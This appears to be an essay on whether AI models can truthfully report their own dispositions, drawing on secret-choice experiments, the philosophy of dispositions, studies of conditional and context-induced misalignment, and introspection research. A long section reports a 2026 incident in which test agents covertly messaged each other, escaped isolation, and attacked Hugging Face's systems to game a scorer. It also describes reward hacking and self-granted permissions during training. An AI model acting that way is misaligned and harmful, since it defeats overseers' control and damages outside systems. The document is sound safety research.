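Sampling lets a model report a choice it never made. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person asked to think of an object might choose a teapot and answer every question with the teapot in mind. A chatbot given the same request need not choose anything, since it can produce answers that fit the ones it has already given.

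If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. The model's internal state before the reply was the same both times, because it depends only on the weights and the preceding text, and neither had changed. The difference must therefore have come from the random draws that produced the reply.

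The question "Which object are you thinking of?" is about the present, and here it has no true answer, even though the weights already determine the probability of every reply. So there may be no fact for a model to report even when its policy is completely fixed.

Later studies tested this. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. In another version, the input included a statement that the model's secret choice was number 8, and the model then gave that answer about 99.9% of the probability. The models could keep to a choice stated in their input, but telling them to choose had not produced one.

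In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had interpreted similar results differently. They also asked models to choose secretly from ten options, and after each turn they asked about the choice in a separate copy of the conversation. When the options were numbers, the answer changed on 17% to 100% of turns, depending on the model. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift. Shkolnikov argues that there was no hidden goal to drift, since each new question creates a new state with its own most likely answer. His results support this, because the changes almost vanished when the input stated a choice.

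Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a neat test based on probability. Suppose a model has chosen a number $X$ from 1 to 10 and answers honestly. It then says "yes" to "Is it $i$?" only when $X = i$, so its rates of saying "yes" to the ten questions must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(X = i) = 1.$$

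Huang and colleagues asked 17 models each question 200 times, starting a new conversation each time. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always said "no", whatever the number. One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had a total of 1.085, close to 1. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence. A model that had chosen a number and lied about it could also fail this test, so a low total doesn't prove that the model hadn't chosen one.

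Huang and colleagues also had models answer up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o still succeeded in only 27.5% of games when the researchers told it the object and gave it the correct rankings of size and weight. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had some cause other than the lack of a chosen object.

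*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for any chatbot whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose the secret word could still be either "jazz" or "fuzz", and the player guesses J. Under the rules, the chatbot must accept the guess if the word is "jazz" and reject it if the word is "fuzz". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the chatbot's reply probabilities must be the same too, and they can't match both required replies.

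The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it does not exclude a model whose weights always lead it to play as if the word were "jazz". That model could play consistently, but it would be following a fixed habit and would not have made a choice in this game. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) makes a similar distinction in discussing rock, paper, scissors. It reserves "thought" for hidden information that the visible text does not determine, and separates this from reflexes and personal bias.

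This distinction limits what the game can show about misconduct. Shanahan and colleagues extend the example to a chatbot's character. In their view, a language model does not commit to one character in advance, but can produce many that fit the conversation, and further text narrows the range. An interview might then reveal only the character it brought out. But companies train models hard towards one kind of assistant, whereas nothing in twenty questions makes a teapot more likely than a lamp. A model can also tend strongly towards one answer without having chosen it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o said "yes" to the number 7 in about 60% of trials and to most other numbers in 5% or fewer.

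Models can also settle on an answer before they state it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* defines the moment of commitment as the earliest point, before the answer appears in the text, when the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and keeps that lead. So the lack of a secret object doesn't imply that a model has settled nothing about a question before it answers, and researchers have to check each case.

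### What the environment adds to a long task

An agent that works for hours receives new input after every action. It opens a folder and the computer lists the files, or it sends an email and somebody replies. Let $h_t$ be everything in its input before step $t$, $a_t$ its action and $e_t$ the environment's response. The probability of a whole series of events is

$$\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(e_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

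where $E$ gives the probabilities of the environment's responses. The weights determine the first factor in each pair, but the second depends on the computers, documents and people that the model happens to meet.

Suppose a model looks through an unfamiliar folder in 10% of its runs. If it finds a password for an outside server there, it copies itself to that server 80% of the time. If one folder in 100 contains such a password, the model copies itself in $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.08\%$ of runs. If every folder contains one, it copies itself in 8% of runs. The model is the same in both cases, and the rate is a hundred times higher in the second only because the company leaves passwords in more folders.

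An agent's own actions also become part of its later input, so an early action chosen by chance can steer what it does afterwards. In one version of Shkolnikov's secret-choice experiment, he let sampling pick an option and added it to the conversation. The models' later preference matched that pick in about 99% of cases. An action that had an even chance of happening can therefore make later ones nearly certain.

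What a model would do also depends on the software around it. Shkolnikov discusses an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The task prompt gave the models their objective. The surrounding software kept calling them, returned the results of their actions and maintained a record, until it reached a stopping condition that its designers had set. Without that software, the same weights could not have carried out a long attack.

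The weights already determine a response to every possible history, because each history is just another input. If someone also specified how the environment would respond to every action, the probability of misconduct would be determined too. But that probability would be a fact about the model and its surroundings together, so the model could not report it from knowledge of itself alone.

We tend to miss this in ordinary talk about dispositions, because it usually doesn't matter which object we say has them. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair has a disposition. In simple cases, any of these descriptions will do. But he adds that sometimes the meeting itself would change the disc or the observer.

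### When the system changes before the test

Lewis was responding to an example by the philosopher C. B. Martin. According to the *simple conditional analysis*, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do so if those conditions arose. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, an *electro-fink*, that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead now. A reversed device could make a live wire go dead whenever a conductor was about to touch it. Schrenk (2010) writes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that Martin showed the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

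AI companies can create the same situation by accident. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for long computer tasks just before giving it access to the file system, and the fine-tuning makes it willing to copy itself. The statement "If this model got access, it would copy itself" is then true of the model interviewed before the fine-tuning, even though its weights at that point would never produce that behaviour. If the company instead adds safety training before granting access, the statement may be false of a model that would have copied itself if given access without that training.

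Lewis's remedy was to hold fixed the internal property that underlies the disposition. Slightly simplified, an object is disposed to break when struck if it has some internal property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would combine with the striking to cause the breaking. For a language model, the natural internal property is its weights. The question "What would you do with file access?" can then mean either what these weights would do with access or what would happen if the company gave the model access. Someone looking for hidden flaws mainly needs to answer the first question, while estimating the risk of deployment requires answering the second.

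A barrier can keep a disposition from showing without removing it. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if somebody struck it, but most philosophers still call it fragile. Similarly, a company's firewall might stop a model from copying itself without changing its tendency to try. If engineers later removed the firewall, they would expose a disposition the model already had.

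Adding memory can change a model's behaviour without any new training. Baldelli and colleagues had four models play Hangman and a game in which the model pretends to be a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. They asked one copy for the secret. In the others, they proposed answers that still fitted the conversation and asked whether each was the secret. The models were consistent in only 2% to 26% of games. They then gave the models a private notepad to update at every turn. With the best versions of the notepad, the largest model's consistency at Hangman rose from 12% to 100%. The notepad worked less well in the medical game, where one of the four models never got above 20% consistency.

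Here too, the objector can say that a notepad is only more text in the input. The weights did not change, and they already determined how the model would respond to each possible note. Memory and tools therefore affect which inputs reach the policy but do not change the policy. Fine-tuning, however, replaces $\theta$ with different weights $\theta'$, so the old policy no longer describes the system. If the company has already chosen the training data and method, some results may be far more likely than others. But those choices are facts about the company, and even repeating a training run with the same data and seed can give a noticeably different model.

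This suggests a way to tell dormant dispositions from unsettled ones. Suppose we tried every combination of inputs, tools, memory and later training that the company might realistically use, each on an exact copy of the model's weights. If every copy behaves the same way when the described situation arises, the disposition is settled, and is merely dormant until then. If some replicate themselves and others don't, the present weights leave the disposition unsettled.

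The word "realistically" is essential. Without it, every disposition would count as unsettled, because with enough training a developer could probably make almost any model do almost anything its abilities allow. We don't call it an open question whether a gentle person is violent just because years of abuse might make them so. The changes that count have to be ones the developer plans or can reasonably expect, and people may disagree about which those are.

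A disposition can also be settled under a narrow description but not under a broad one. The model in the 1,000-realization example has a settled tendency to copy itself on 20 particular inputs, but whether it would copy itself "if it got access" is unsettled as long as nobody knows how often such inputs will come up.

### Whether a complete policy would reveal a goal

An auditor who knew a model's whole policy, meaning the probability of every output for every possible input, might still not know what the model wants, if it wants anything. One reason is that a policy alone never identifies a unique reward. If a policy earns the highest possible average return under a reward $R$, then over episodes of a fixed length it also does so under $2R + 3$, because doubling every reward and adding a constant doesn't change how policies rank. And if the reward is always zero, every policy is equally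 good.

Most of these differences, such as whether a model values something once or twice over, are harmless. A complete policy would also rule out many goals that fit only the observed behaviour. For example, if a model seemed to copy itself in order to survive, the auditor could check whether it still did so on inputs where copying would not help it survive.

Shkolnikov tested a version of this by telling the model playing the trader that its objective was to maximise returns, then varying whether concealing the tip would preserve or forfeit its gains. If the model had been pursuing that objective, the instruction should have made it conceal less when concealment lost money. Instead, on positively framed questions, the instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 when it forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4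 points. The stated objective therefore did not explain the instruction's effect. Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory, partly because his checks did not adequately establish that the models had properly registered the payoffs.

He also claims more broadly that no behaviour can establish that a model has an objective of its own, because training, the current input and chance already explain everything it does. This seems too strong if it rests only on where an objective came from, since genes and upbringing help to explain what people want and we still think of those wants as theirs. His evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that deceptive behaviour in a test may come from a role or objective the experimenter supplied, and may disappear when that role or objective is removed.

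How far a model's complete policy determines its goals depends on what a goal is. If having a goal only means having the right pattern of dispositions, the policy determines the model's goals as far as anything does, though more than one description may fit equally well. If a goal has to be represented inside the network, two models with identical outputs could have different goals, and an auditor would need to examine their internal workings. An honest model asked "What do you want?" might therefore have no single correct answer to give, even if its behaviour were settled in every detail. The argument about interviews doesn't depend on what a goal is, because its second premise is about behaviour.

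### How much is settled

The fixed-weights objection holds for one exact input and one choice of sampling settings. The probability that the model copies itself is then already a fact, whether or not anyone has run the test, and only the outcome of a particular run remains open. If that probability is high, any output denying this would be a false claim about the model's own weights.

A model's general tendency is often settled too. If a model would almost never copy itself in any realistic version of a situation, or would almost always do so, the exact version hardly matters, and Premise 2 is false for that behaviour.

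Premise 2 still holds when the answer depends on details the description omits, or when the company may change the model before it meets the situation. In the example with 1,000 realizations, the honest reply would have been "between 0 and 100%, depending on what you give me". An auditor can narrow that range by specifying the inputs, tools and environment, but no answer about the present weights can cover training that nobody has planned yet.

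## Distribution shift, deployment cues and new affordances

An auditor might ask a model whether it would copy itself to escape retirement. That situation would be new to the model in several ways. The model would be reading office email, which may look quite unlike the examples in its safety training. Something in the email might suggest that it is in real use rather than a test. It would also have access to files and commands it never had before. Any of these changes could bring out misconduct, but they differ in how much of that misconduct the model's weights already determine.

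### Good advice in the wrong place

In a pure distribution shift, only the kind of input changes. The weights stay the same, so any tendency the model shows on the new input was already there as a dormant disposition. Developers might hope to avoid bad dispositions by removing every harmful example from the training data.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a study from September 2026, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. For each of three subjects (gender, privacy and safety), the researchers had a language model write 1,000 training examples of appropriate behaviour and 1,000 test questions where the same behaviour would be wrong. The gender examples involved choosing animals by sex for breeding, while the test questions were about treating people equally. The privacy examples encouraged scientists to keep and share research data, while the test questions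 were about things like the personal data of an app's users. The safety examples described real but dangerous behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs, while the test questions were about keeping people safe.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on each set of examples. Another model then judged their answers to the test questions. The ranges below cover the four models.

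| Subject of the test questions | Misaligned answers before fine-tuning | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misalignment was mostly limited to the matching subject. On eight general questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. A company that relied on those questions would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Reading the training examples wouldn't have helped either, since each one was fine in its own context.

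Adding general safety data did not reliably help. In the privacy experiment, misconduct stayed high even when the researchers mixed in four times as many safety examples as original ones, but 50 examples of good advice about personal data returned it to its original level. Similarly, the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin once a few training levels had it in random places. Both remedies take few examples, but only if someone already knows which situations to include.

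The researchers also looked for the cause inside the networks. Suppose part of a network represents a question as a list of numbers $h$ and multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$. If fine-tuning changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the output for that question changes by

$$h(W + \Delta W) - hW = h\,\Delta W.$$

Two questions with similar values of $h$ will therefore get similar changes, even if their right answers differ. Real networks have many layers, so this is only a rough guide, but the measurements fitted it. The models represented the training and test questions similarly, and fine-tuning moved both sets of representations in similar directions. When the researchers made the representations less alike during fine-tuning, misconduct fell substantially in most cases, though the models still learned most of what the examples taught.

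Shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect, because rewording the test questions reduced the misconduct without removing it. The researchers designed their data to produce the problem, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in practice. However, they found a milder version when they trained models on examples from Dolly, an existing public dataset. They picked out 391 examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models fine-tuned on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, than models fine-tuned on 391 random examples from Dolly.

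In the fine-tuned models, this misconduct was dormant, and anyone who asked the right questions could have found it. The original models rarely gave misaligned answers on gender equality and privacy, so an auditor who interviewed one of them would have been examining weights that did not yet have the tendency. At that stage, the tendency was unsettled if the company had not yet chosen the fine-tuning examples. If it had, the auditor might still have predicted the result, since misconduct rose in all four models on all three subjects.

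### Cues left over from training

A model's behaviour can also depend on a small detail of the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning. The first is to mix the bad training examples with good ones, and the second is to train on good examples afterwards. The third, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to learn to misbehave more broadly.

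All three methods made models look much better on ordinary test questions, but misaligned answers came back when a prompt resembled the training data. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes always contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The researchers then asked the model pairs of general questions and collected 100 answers to each. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Asking how to make a quick buck produced no misaligned answers, but adding "in the maritime industry" raised the rate to 4.3%. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test unrelated to the sea.

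Several other experiments used code with security flaws that, in most cases, the user hadn't asked for. The cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string inside a code template. The questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% | up to 8.7% |
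| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

Without the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. A low rate on ordinary questions was therefore weak evidence of how much insecure code the model had been trained on. The average could also mislead, because on some questions a model trained on more insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers.

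The last row of the table comes from training in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. An earlier study had found no broad misalignment after this training. Dubiński and colleagues found broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 when they wrote their test questions as requests for teaching material, but almost none in GPT-4o.

Inoculation prompting produced some strange triggers. The researchers mixed 90 questions and answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him into about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Models trained on this mixture said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. The researchers then trained ten new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler unless the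 test prompt contained a further instruction. Those nine did so nearly 100% of the time when given the original instruction, and at substantial rates even when given the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Chance affected which prompts worked. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others that differed only in random seed did so 90% of the time. The jailbreak study similarly found that separate training runs on the same data left models with different weak points in their refusals.

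The fixes still helped. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave many misaligned answers to only two of the eight test questions. Inoculation also worked better when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to how companies do reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, training this way cut misaligned answers under the exact training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6% and removed them under similar instructions. It also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen one. The researchers describe their experiments as small and artificial, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial model.

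All of this misconduct was dormant. Once training had ended, the model's weights determined how often it would give a bad answer about a fishing trip, and a tester could have found out by asking about one. But a developer who didn't know about the poisoned recipes would have had no particular reason to mention fish in a test.

Customers who ask about the sea more would see the misconduct more often, so a fishing company could see it far more than most.

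### Signs that the model is in real use

A *deployment cue* is a feature of the input that suggests to the model that it is in real use rather than in training or a test. Examples might include genuine customer records or a conversation too long and messy for anyone to have invented. The worry is that a model could behave well when it seems to be in a test and badly when it seems to be in use.

The cues in the fish and code experiments resemble the training data. A model can't tell from being on a fishing trip whether it is in a test, so these cues only stand in for deployment cues. The experiments still show that a model can tie broad misconduct to an incidental feature that ordinary tests leave out. But the experimenters put the link between fish and harm into the training data, so their results don't show that ordinary training links misconduct to signs of real use.

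Deployment cues would also be harder to test for. A tester can add a fishing trip to a question in a few seconds, but it takes much more work to build a fake company that a capable model can't tell from a real one.

A comparison from OpenAI comes closer to the actual worry. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new test that OpenAI then built to measure how often models compromise computer systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the simpler setup it uses for research.

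The same model can behave very differently in a product setting and a research setting. OpenAI changed the surrounding software and the instructions together, and the product instructions encourage models to stay within bounds. The models may simply have followed those instructions, so the difference in behavior doesn't establish that they acted on a belief about being deployed.

The difference was also reassuring in one respect, because there was less misconduct in the setting that looked like real use. That would not reassure somebody using the models for research. An auditor who tested only the product version would have underestimated how much misconduct the same weights produce with a different prompt.

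To isolate the effect of a deployment cue, an experimenter would have to keep the task, tools and instructions the same and change only the evidence about whether the situation is real. If misconduct then changed, the response to the cue would be a dormant disposition, like the response to the fishing trip. The cues that a future customer's system will contain could still be unsettled.

### New things a model can do

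Unlike cues, which change what a model can infer, new tools and permissions change what effects it can have. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues call these *affordances* in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). Apollo Research, where most of them worked, defines affordances in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that an AI system's surroundings give it. Affordances determine which of its capabilities a system has the chance to use. For example, a model may know how to write a damaging email, but it can't send one without an email account.

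When a model gains a new affordance, such as an email tool, its input includes something like a description of the tool, and its output has effects, since a command that used to be just text now sends a message. If the weights stay the same, they already determine how the model would respond to each possible description of the tool, but not what it will find when it uses the tool.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, according to the summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*. This is sensible when a company decides to give a model internet access, because somebody can examine the decision first. In the ExploitGym case, though, the agents found the new affordances that mattered by themselves, so there was no proposal to audit.

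The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on it, and each was supposed to be cut off from the others and from the open internet. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't allow a working attack.

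Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that a shared service for installing software also let them leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

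Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. But they had wrongly concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check *how* they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so METR thinks they could have got full marks by submitting those answers. Instead, they started large projects to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for information about how it worked.

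### Whether the aim came before the opening

Access to Hugging Face may have revealed an existing aim to attack other companies, or the agents may have formed that aim after they saw the opportunity. The records give some support to each account, depending on how broadly one describes the aim.

The agents seem to have decided to attack Hugging Face along the way. In METR's reconstruction, the agent that started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help it cheat. Another agent found a way into the company's systems two days later. Participation then rose quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

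METR also had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted a solution or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials. Only 44 seemed to be exploring whatever opportunities came up. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. METR's later count suggests that most of this exploring served the agents' existing goal of getting a passing score.

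That broader purpose came from training. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself extra permissions on the computer and changed the time directly. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs.

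OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes this led agents to look for other ways to communicate when they didn't have it. By May 2026, agents in training were already leaving notes for one another in the same software service. At the time, OpenAI was training the research model that later drove the attack.

The situation in July was partly familiar to these models. Training had already rewarded them for getting around obstacles, and some had encountered improvised message boards. In May, agents in other work had used other people's Hugging Face credentials, although OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. The incident is therefore better evidence of how models behave when they get a much bigger opportunity to act on a habit from training than of how they behave in completely unfamiliar situations.

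Even the aim of getting a passing score doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others on the board. Several of them reasoned that their own chances were already poor, so they may have had little to lose. Others gave in to pressure from fellow agents. "Pass my task", "beat the scorer" and "help the group" each explain some of what the agents did. An agent couldn't have aimed to help this particular group before it discovered that the group existed.

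OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked were a few percent at most. Among agents already on the message board when the opening appeared, over 90% joined the attack. Whether this model would attack another company during a security test therefore depends heavily on whether the situation described is one where its fellow agents have already started an attack.

These percentages don't come from a controlled experiment. Agents reached the board partly because they had already been looking for ways to cheat, so the second figure reflects their earlier choices as well as the opportunity. Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

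By July, the research model had a settled tendency to look for forbidden routes when the permitted one was blocked. OpenAI had already rewarded this tendency, and its own records contained examples. A broad description would not settle whether a given agent would attack Hugging Face, because that depended on whether the agent got an impossible task, had enough time and found the other agents. In an earlier version of the model, even the general tendency may have been unsettled, since months of further training were still to come.

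The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and METR found that they also recognised it as unethical. They went ahead because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. This is like the earlier finding that some models call an action harmful when asked about it and then take it anyway. So an auditor who tested whether the agents knew the rules would have learned little about whether they would follow them.

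There are good reasons to be careful with this account of their motives. METR's team didn't have time to check the sorting of reasons in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reasoning that agents write down may also leave out some of what influences them, although here they often wrote openly about cheating. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of his work with METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly wanted to fool the scorer.

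METR also agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter most for deciding how much of the behaviour was determined before the incident. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wants AI companies to investigate what motives led to serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. It also reported that, according to METR, agents at Anthropic had escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

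Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes anyone asking the models before July what they would do if they reached another company's systems. So the incident can't show whether they would have denied it, or whether a denial would have been a lie, a mistake or a guess. An auditor might have learned something by asking more generally what the research model does when a task turns out to be impossible, since its training had already produced many examples. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack, so it is too late to try this, and METR's investigators couldn't question it.

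## How a model answers a question about what it would do

According to premise 3, there must already be a fact for a model to report. According to premise 4, a model must simulate itself to answer a question about a hypothetical case, and it does so unreliably. Whether these premises are true depends on how the model produces its answer. At least five processes could lead a model to tell an auditor, "I would not copy myself."

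| Where the answer comes from | What must already exist | When it could be right about a situation the model has not met |
|---|---|---|
| A learned self-description | A statement about the model, stored in its weights | Training also produced the behaviour that the statement describes |
| General knowledge of AI assistants | Regularities in how AI assistants behave | This model behaves like most others |
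| Reading out a tendency | An internal state that drives the behaviour and also shapes the answer | The same state is active in the interview and in the new situation |
| Self-simulation | A policy that fixes a response to the input in question | The model can reconstruct the input and compute its response |
| An intention | Nothing about the future behaviour | The decision lasts, and the model acts on it |

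The "must" in premise 4 is therefore too strong. A model can answer without simulating anything, and often it probably does.

### Answers that need no simulation

If a company trains a model on conversations in which the assistant says it accepts being shut down, the model can repeat this to an auditor without drawing on any other information about itself. In a harmless example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own design. Such an answer reflects what the model has already learned to say. Later fine-tuning could change how the model reacts to a shutdown without changing what it tells the auditor.

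Blandfort and Pawar suspect that most self-descriptions come from general knowledge of AI assistants, which are widely described in pretraining text. In their tests, models did about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about themselves. An answer based on general knowledge is one that any other well-informed model could give. It can be right about a new situation if most models would behave alike in it, but it fails where the model being asked is unusual, and those are the cases an auditor most needs to know about.

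A model's answer would be more informative if it came from the tendency that produces the behaviour. Suppose training has given a model an internal pattern that becomes active whenever an irreversible action comes up and makes the model hold back. The same pattern might also become active when an auditor merely asks about such an action. If it then influenced the answer, both the answer and the behaviour would depend on that pattern.

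Lindsey tested whether models can report their internal patterns. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. He added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, the two most capable models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows models monitoring their own states. They added a condition in which they used only the prompt to push the model towards the concept and added nothing to its activations. Four openly available models often reported an injection in this condition too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

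A model's answer about itself can also look like introspection when it is based on text that anyone could read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their own sampling temperature. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as well.

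A readout could predict behaviour in a new situation if the tendency behind it is broad enough to be active during the interview. It can't predict behaviour that depends on an unsettled disposition, because nothing in the present model determines that behaviour.

### What self-simulation involves

Suppose a model would continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If asked what the second character of its response to those words would be, it should answer "u". Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Looking Inward* to explain how self-simulation might work. Earlier layers of the network would compute "Fuji", much as they would if given the words alone, and later layers would pick out its second letter. Both steps would happen without the model writing "Fuji", in one *forward pass*, a single run through the network's layers that gives the probabilities for the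 next token. Binder and colleagues call this mechanism speculation, since they measured only the answers.

In this example, the model's behaviour and its answer are responses to different inputs. Let $x$ be the unfinished sentence, $q(x)$ the question that contains it, and $f$ the property being asked about, here the second character. The behaviour $y$ comes from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, but the answer comes from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q(x))$. For the answer to be right, the network has to work out $f(y)$ while processing $q(x)$. Having a policy doesn't guarantee this, because the words "Suppose you were asked" can change how the network processes everything after them.

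The auditor's question about copying makes the task harder because it only describes the situation and includes no $x$. To answer by simulation, the model would have to do the following.

1. Fill in an input that fits the description, with the emails, file listings and instructions that a working agent would see.
2. Compute its response as if that input were real, even though the actual input is an interview.
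3. Predict what the computer or the other people would do next, add this to the imagined input, and repeat for every further action.
4. Judge whether the resulting course of action counts as copying itself.
5. Give that result as its answer, even if the result is unflattering.

When an auditor asks a model what it would do in a described situation, the description fits many inputs, and each simulation covers only one of them. If the model behaves worse when it seems to be in real use, it also has to compute what it would do under that impression while the auditor's question suggests that it is not in real use.

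Still, self-simulation weakens one reading of premise 3. If an auditor supplies an exact input, how the model would respond is already a fact about its current weights. A model that could simulate itself well could therefore compute that response, even if it had never met the situation.

### One model predicts itself, another predicts it

A model could answer correctly by drawing on general knowledge or examples of its past behaviour, so correct answers alone don't show that it simulated itself. Binder and colleagues therefore compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with predictions of that behaviour by a second model that had seen the same kind of evidence.

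The researchers first gave a model, M1, many ordinary prompts and recorded its responses. The prompts asked it to continue a passage from Wikipedia, extend a list of animals or numbers, or choose between options. From each response they made a question about a property of that response, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured the option that made more money. They asked about properties because, if asked for the whole response, a model could ignore the word "suppose" in the question and just answer the prompt.

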